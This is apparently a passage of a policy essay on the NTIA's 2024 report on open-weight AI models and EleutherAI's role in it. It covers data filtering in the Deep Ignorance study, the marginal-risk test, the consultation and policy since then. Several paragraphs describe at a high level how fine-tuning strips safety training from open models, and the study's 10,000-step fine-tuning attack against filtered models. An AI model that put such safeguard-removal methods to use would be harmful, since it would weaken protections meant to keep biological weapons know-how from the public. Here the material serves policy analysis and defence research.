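EleutherAI later worked on answering the objection that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. Fine-tuning can do this because safety training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tried leaving that knowledge out from the start.

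They built a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They attacked the models trained on filtered data by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted substantially, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. The team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

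The paper also reports that a filtered model can still use dangerous material it does not know if someone supplies that material in the prompt or through a search tool. The team therefore recommended filtering as one layer of defence among several.

Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security had described a related problem to the NTIA in 2024. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final" once the weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* makes that decision harder to reverse, but an attacker with more data and computing power than the team used might still reverse it.

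Filtering also depends on knowing in advance what to remove. In 2024 MIRI noted the same limit in research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning. It called the research promising and thought it might one day make a model safe to release, if the model lacked dangerous abilities to begin with, but developers would first have to overcome the need to list the dangerous tasks by hand. Filtering suits biological weapons, where the hazardous knowledge is specialised and experts can recognise it. It offers much less against persuasion or fraud, which draw on skills found throughout ordinary text.

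## How the July 2024 report weighed the argument

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were currently appropriate or that they never would be. It wanted the government to actively monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

EleutherAI had asked for no restrictions, and the NTIA recommended none for the time being. But the agency did not endorse EleutherAI's claim that a restriction would sacrifice a lot and achieve little. It declined to judge whether open models bring more marginal risk than benefit, because models were changing too fast to extrapolate from current ones. It also left narrower questions open, such as whether open weights help safety research more than they help misuse.

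### The three options

NTIA compared restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. A restriction could be a ban on wide distribution, an export control, a licence for firms that receive the weights, or a compulsory staged release. Restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from would-be weapon makers and deny rival countries a head start. NTIA weighed these benefits against slower safety research, the loss of talent and investment to more permissive countries, and the chance that foreign developers would publish similar models anyway. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

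Promotion could mean subsidies or government purchasing rules that favour open models. The agency thought that promoting open models, or not intervening, would leave the government less able to understand or respond to new risks. Monitoring also had drawbacks, since it would need a large public investment and could burden small companies with disclosures. If the government monitored badly, it would spend the money without reducing the risks much.

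NTIA found that the evidence did not settle the question for either side, and its policy leaves developers free to publish while that uncertainty lasts. It wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", and that the government should consider intervening once marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, a position GitHub had argued for and MIRI had opposed. One of NTIA's reasons was that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the question.

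### What counts as marginal

A risk or benefit had to meet three conditions before NTIA would call it marginal:

1. Its size differs between dual-use foundation models with open weights and those without.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, and than for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
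3. It comes from models that developers will release in the future, over and above what already released models bring.

The comparison with closed models and older technology follows proposals from commenters such as Stanford HAI (2024). The condition about future releases goes beyond those proposals. The agency reasoned that a restriction does the most good before a model is released, and added that this condition matters mainly for policies that restrict weights.

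EleutherAI's models do poorly on this test. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, so it falls outside the definition and is part of the baseline. If researchers can already edit facts in a model that small, a larger open model adds a marginal benefit only to the extent that it lets them do more. The same reasoning applies to harm, so any harm GPT-4chan did on its message board is also part of the baseline.

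The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, is above NTIA's line of 10 billion but arguably below the executive order's "tens of billions". GPT-NeoX-20B is big enough by either measure. NTIA offered no evidence that either model was good at dangerous tasks or could easily become so, but it used the term "dual-use foundation model" loosely elsewhere, applying it to Mixtral 8x7B without identifying anything dangerous that model could do. In any case, all three EleutherAI models were public well before 2024, so none meets the condition about future releases.

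NTIA wrote that research on released models provides a baseline but reveals little about future releases, except where it helps people predict what those models will be able to do. This greatly weakens any argument from past releases. EleutherAI can still use its record to show which kinds of study need a model's weights, but not to show that publishing a far more capable model would do more good than harm. WormGPT is equally weak evidence against publishing one.

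Under this test, every release also raises the baseline, so a series of developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully describe the added risk as small. The agency saw part of this problem, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. But its conditions measure only the risk added by each release, not the total added by all of them.

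### Small models on both sides of the ledger

NTIA sometimes considered models below its own size limit. In its chapter on harms to society, it acknowledged extrapolating from smaller models because no image generator with public weights had more than 10 billion parameters. Its main example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million. People had used that model and its fine-tuned descendants to make sexual images of children, and had used open models to make sexual images of adults without their consent. The agency concluded that open models increased the marginal risk of this material over both closed models and older technology. This is the document's firmest finding of marginal risk, and it is based on models too small to meet the size condition.

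NTIA was just as lenient about benefits, so this does not look like a double standard against open models. Its example of an open model that helps defend computer networks was Security-BERT, which it conceded in an endnote is too small to qualify as a dual-use foundation model. The research it cited from EleutherAI's comment used the GPT-Neo models, which are also too small. The agency even used the small size of image generators as an argument against restriction, because a rule limited to dual-use foundation models would not cover the tools that make the abusive images.

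The NTIA was also more careful about other harms. It found mixed evidence on political deepfakes and disinformation, and noted that a closed voice-cloning model had produced a fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. Overall, the agency departed from its own rule in ways that favored each side.

The size limit deserves more criticism than the agency's departures from it. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, yet only the older model is large enough to meet the definition. NTIA advised the government to look at ten factors instead, including the training data, the range of tasks a model can perform and how many people use it.

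### Research and outside audits

The agency accepted much of EleutherAI's case on research. It agreed that open weights can advance safety research, including interpretability, and make it easier for neutral outsiders to check a developer's own safety tests. It also said that open weights benefit people who build products. For example, someone building an online therapy chatbot on an open model can add filters for harmful mental health advice, which the original developer may never have considered.

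The report's example for alignment research was Llama 2, which researchers had used to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. NTIA noted that the method came from OpenAI, a company with closed models. So the example shows that open weights let more people work on a technique, but not that open weights were needed to develop it. The agency also warned that, as models improve, the research benefit must be weighed against the risk of developers using open weights without regard for safety, which could lead to a "race to the bottom".

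The agency judged that auditors need access to weights for most useful testing, but that more exhaustive testing also requires data and source code. This again favours EleutherAI's way of releasing a model. The agency was similarly cautious about research in general, because the benefit of open weights depends on whether researchers also have computing power and training data. The commenter Anthony Barrett, like RAND, had suggested controlled access instead.

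### Where EleutherAI appears

NTIA named EleutherAI once in its main text, in a list of developers that had released models with open weights. An endnote to the list explains that naming a company implies no judgement of it, good or bad. The four citations of EleutherAI's comment are all in the endnotes:

| Endnote | What the agency took from EleutherAI | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | The lag between closed and open models is hard to predict, and funding is the main constraint | A dissent from the estimates of other commenters |
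| 197 | Google's researchers needed the Pile and GPT-Neo to study memorisation | Some research needs more access than closed models offer |
| 232 | Open weights let more people work on safety and audit models | Restrictions could slow safety research |
| 233 | Examples of research that used open models | Restrictions could hamper research on foundation models |

The last two are among the arguments NTIA listed against restriction, so EleutherAI's comment did contribute to the discussion of the option that NTIA turned down. The agency presented those arguments as possibilities and weighed them against arguments for restriction.

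GPT-J appears in endnote 32 only because Stability AI mentioned it. Stability AI had written that an open model such as GPT-J took about 28 months to approach the performance of "a closed model such as GPT-2", and contrasted this with its eight-month figure for Llama 2 to argue that the gap was narrowing. The agency reproduced the comparison without comment. But OpenAI had published GPT-2's full weights in 2019, before GPT-J existed, so the 28 months do not measure a lag between closed and open models.

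The report also mentions some of EleutherAI's work without naming the group. A note on safety research cites a paper on erasing concepts from a model's internal representations; its lead author, Nora Belrose, worked at EleutherAI. Another note quotes a commenter's list of influential tests that includes "Harness", presumably EleutherAI's software for evaluating language models. The report does not mention Pythia or GPT-NeoX-20B. Pythia is a surprising omission because it would have shown more clearly than Llama 2 what researchers can do when a developer publishes data and checkpoints as well as weights.

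### Did the agency listen?

Susan Aaronson, who studies data and AI governance at George Washington University, argued in *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) that the NTIA did not respond to the comments, "barely referred" to them, and included no details about the public response in its final report.

The claim about details is wrong. A single endnote, on whether marginal risk is the right measure, quotes 17 commenters, and other endnotes quote groups of commenters on degrees of openness and on open models' lag behind closed ones. The notes include both disagreement and support. In the same paper, Aaronson wrote that the agency reached its view of the benefits of open models "after reviewing public comments and doing its own research".

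The complaint that NTIA did not respond to comments is stronger. Aaronson judged the consultation partly by the principles of an international association for public participation, one of which is that officials should tell participants how their input affected the decision. NTIA rarely explained why it preferred one commenter's argument to another's. An endnote with 17 quotations shows that somebody read the comments, but not that any of them changed the agency's mind. The endnotes do not cite MIRI's comment, although the agency did cite the Partnership on AI, another non-profit, for the point that a release cannot be undone.

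In its original notice, NTIA said it would use the responses to prepare a report to the president, but it did not promise to reply to them. US agencies must answer significant comments when they make binding rules, but this report was only advisory. Aaronson was holding it to a higher standard than the law sets, which is reasonable but different from showing that the agency ignored the public.

Aaronson's figures on who took part are useful whatever one thinks of that charge. After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments:

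- 241 from individuals
- 30 from firms
- 25 from think tanks, universities and other research bodies
- 17 from non-profits and charities
- 9 from business or trade associations
- 4 from others

Individuals sent 74% of the comments, but those the agency quoted by name were mostly specialists, such as Caleb Withers. Many others commented anonymously. Few commenters were ordinary consumers, and most commenters skipped most of the agency's 52 questions and sub-questions.

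Most commenters seemed to favour open models, but in a 2023 online poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The question mentioned biological weapons among the arguments against, which may have increased opposition. Even so, the agency would have learned little about public opinion by counting the comments for and against.

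### The plan for monitoring

The recommendation depended on the government's ability to notice a dangerous model in time, and NTIA admitted that it could not yet do so for many risks. It proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with preset thresholds, and act when a risk crossed one.

The most important evidence would come from closed models. If open models match them months or years later, officials can test today's best closed model to learn in advance what people will soon be able to download. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to keep measuring it. It also wanted the government to require audits of some closed models where the law allowed. EleutherAI had called the delay hard to predict, and measuring it regularly is a sensible response, at least while closed models stay ahead.

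An appendix uses a grid to show how a threshold might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from that of an average adult to a specialised doctorate, and how hard the materials are to get. If an average adult could do it with materials from a local shop, officials would consider restricting certain models, restricting the materials, or controlling how customers fine-tune closed models. If it still took a doctorate and materials from a lightly regulated supplier, they would do nothing. The agency offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

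In its July 2024 report, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people any more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. This claim was stronger than NTIA's evidence allowed. On the same pages, the agency called the comparison with search engines unclear and warned that earlier tests might not have covered every open model. Johns Hopkins had also told the agency that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools such as Evo could help someone design a weapon.

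The statement is now out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used its closed model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, and released it under stricter safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of its open model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable in biology as possible. The company judged that the copy stayed below its "High" risk level and added little to what other open models could already do, a comparison close to the agency's test of marginal risk.

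### After the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which moved federal policy from monitoring open models towards promoting them. The plan left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer, called for a "supportive environment for open models", and described them as valuable to start-ups, academic research and American influence abroad. It assigned NTIA to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

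Some testing continued under the plan, which asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. The center's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights were already public, found that they performed worse and were less secure than American models. NTIA had wanted the government to collect this kind of evidence, but the plan did not tie such results to thresholds for restricting weights.

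In 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by some months. Officials therefore have little time to prepare before open models match the capabilities of the best closed ones, and restricting American developers would not stop the release of the leading open models.
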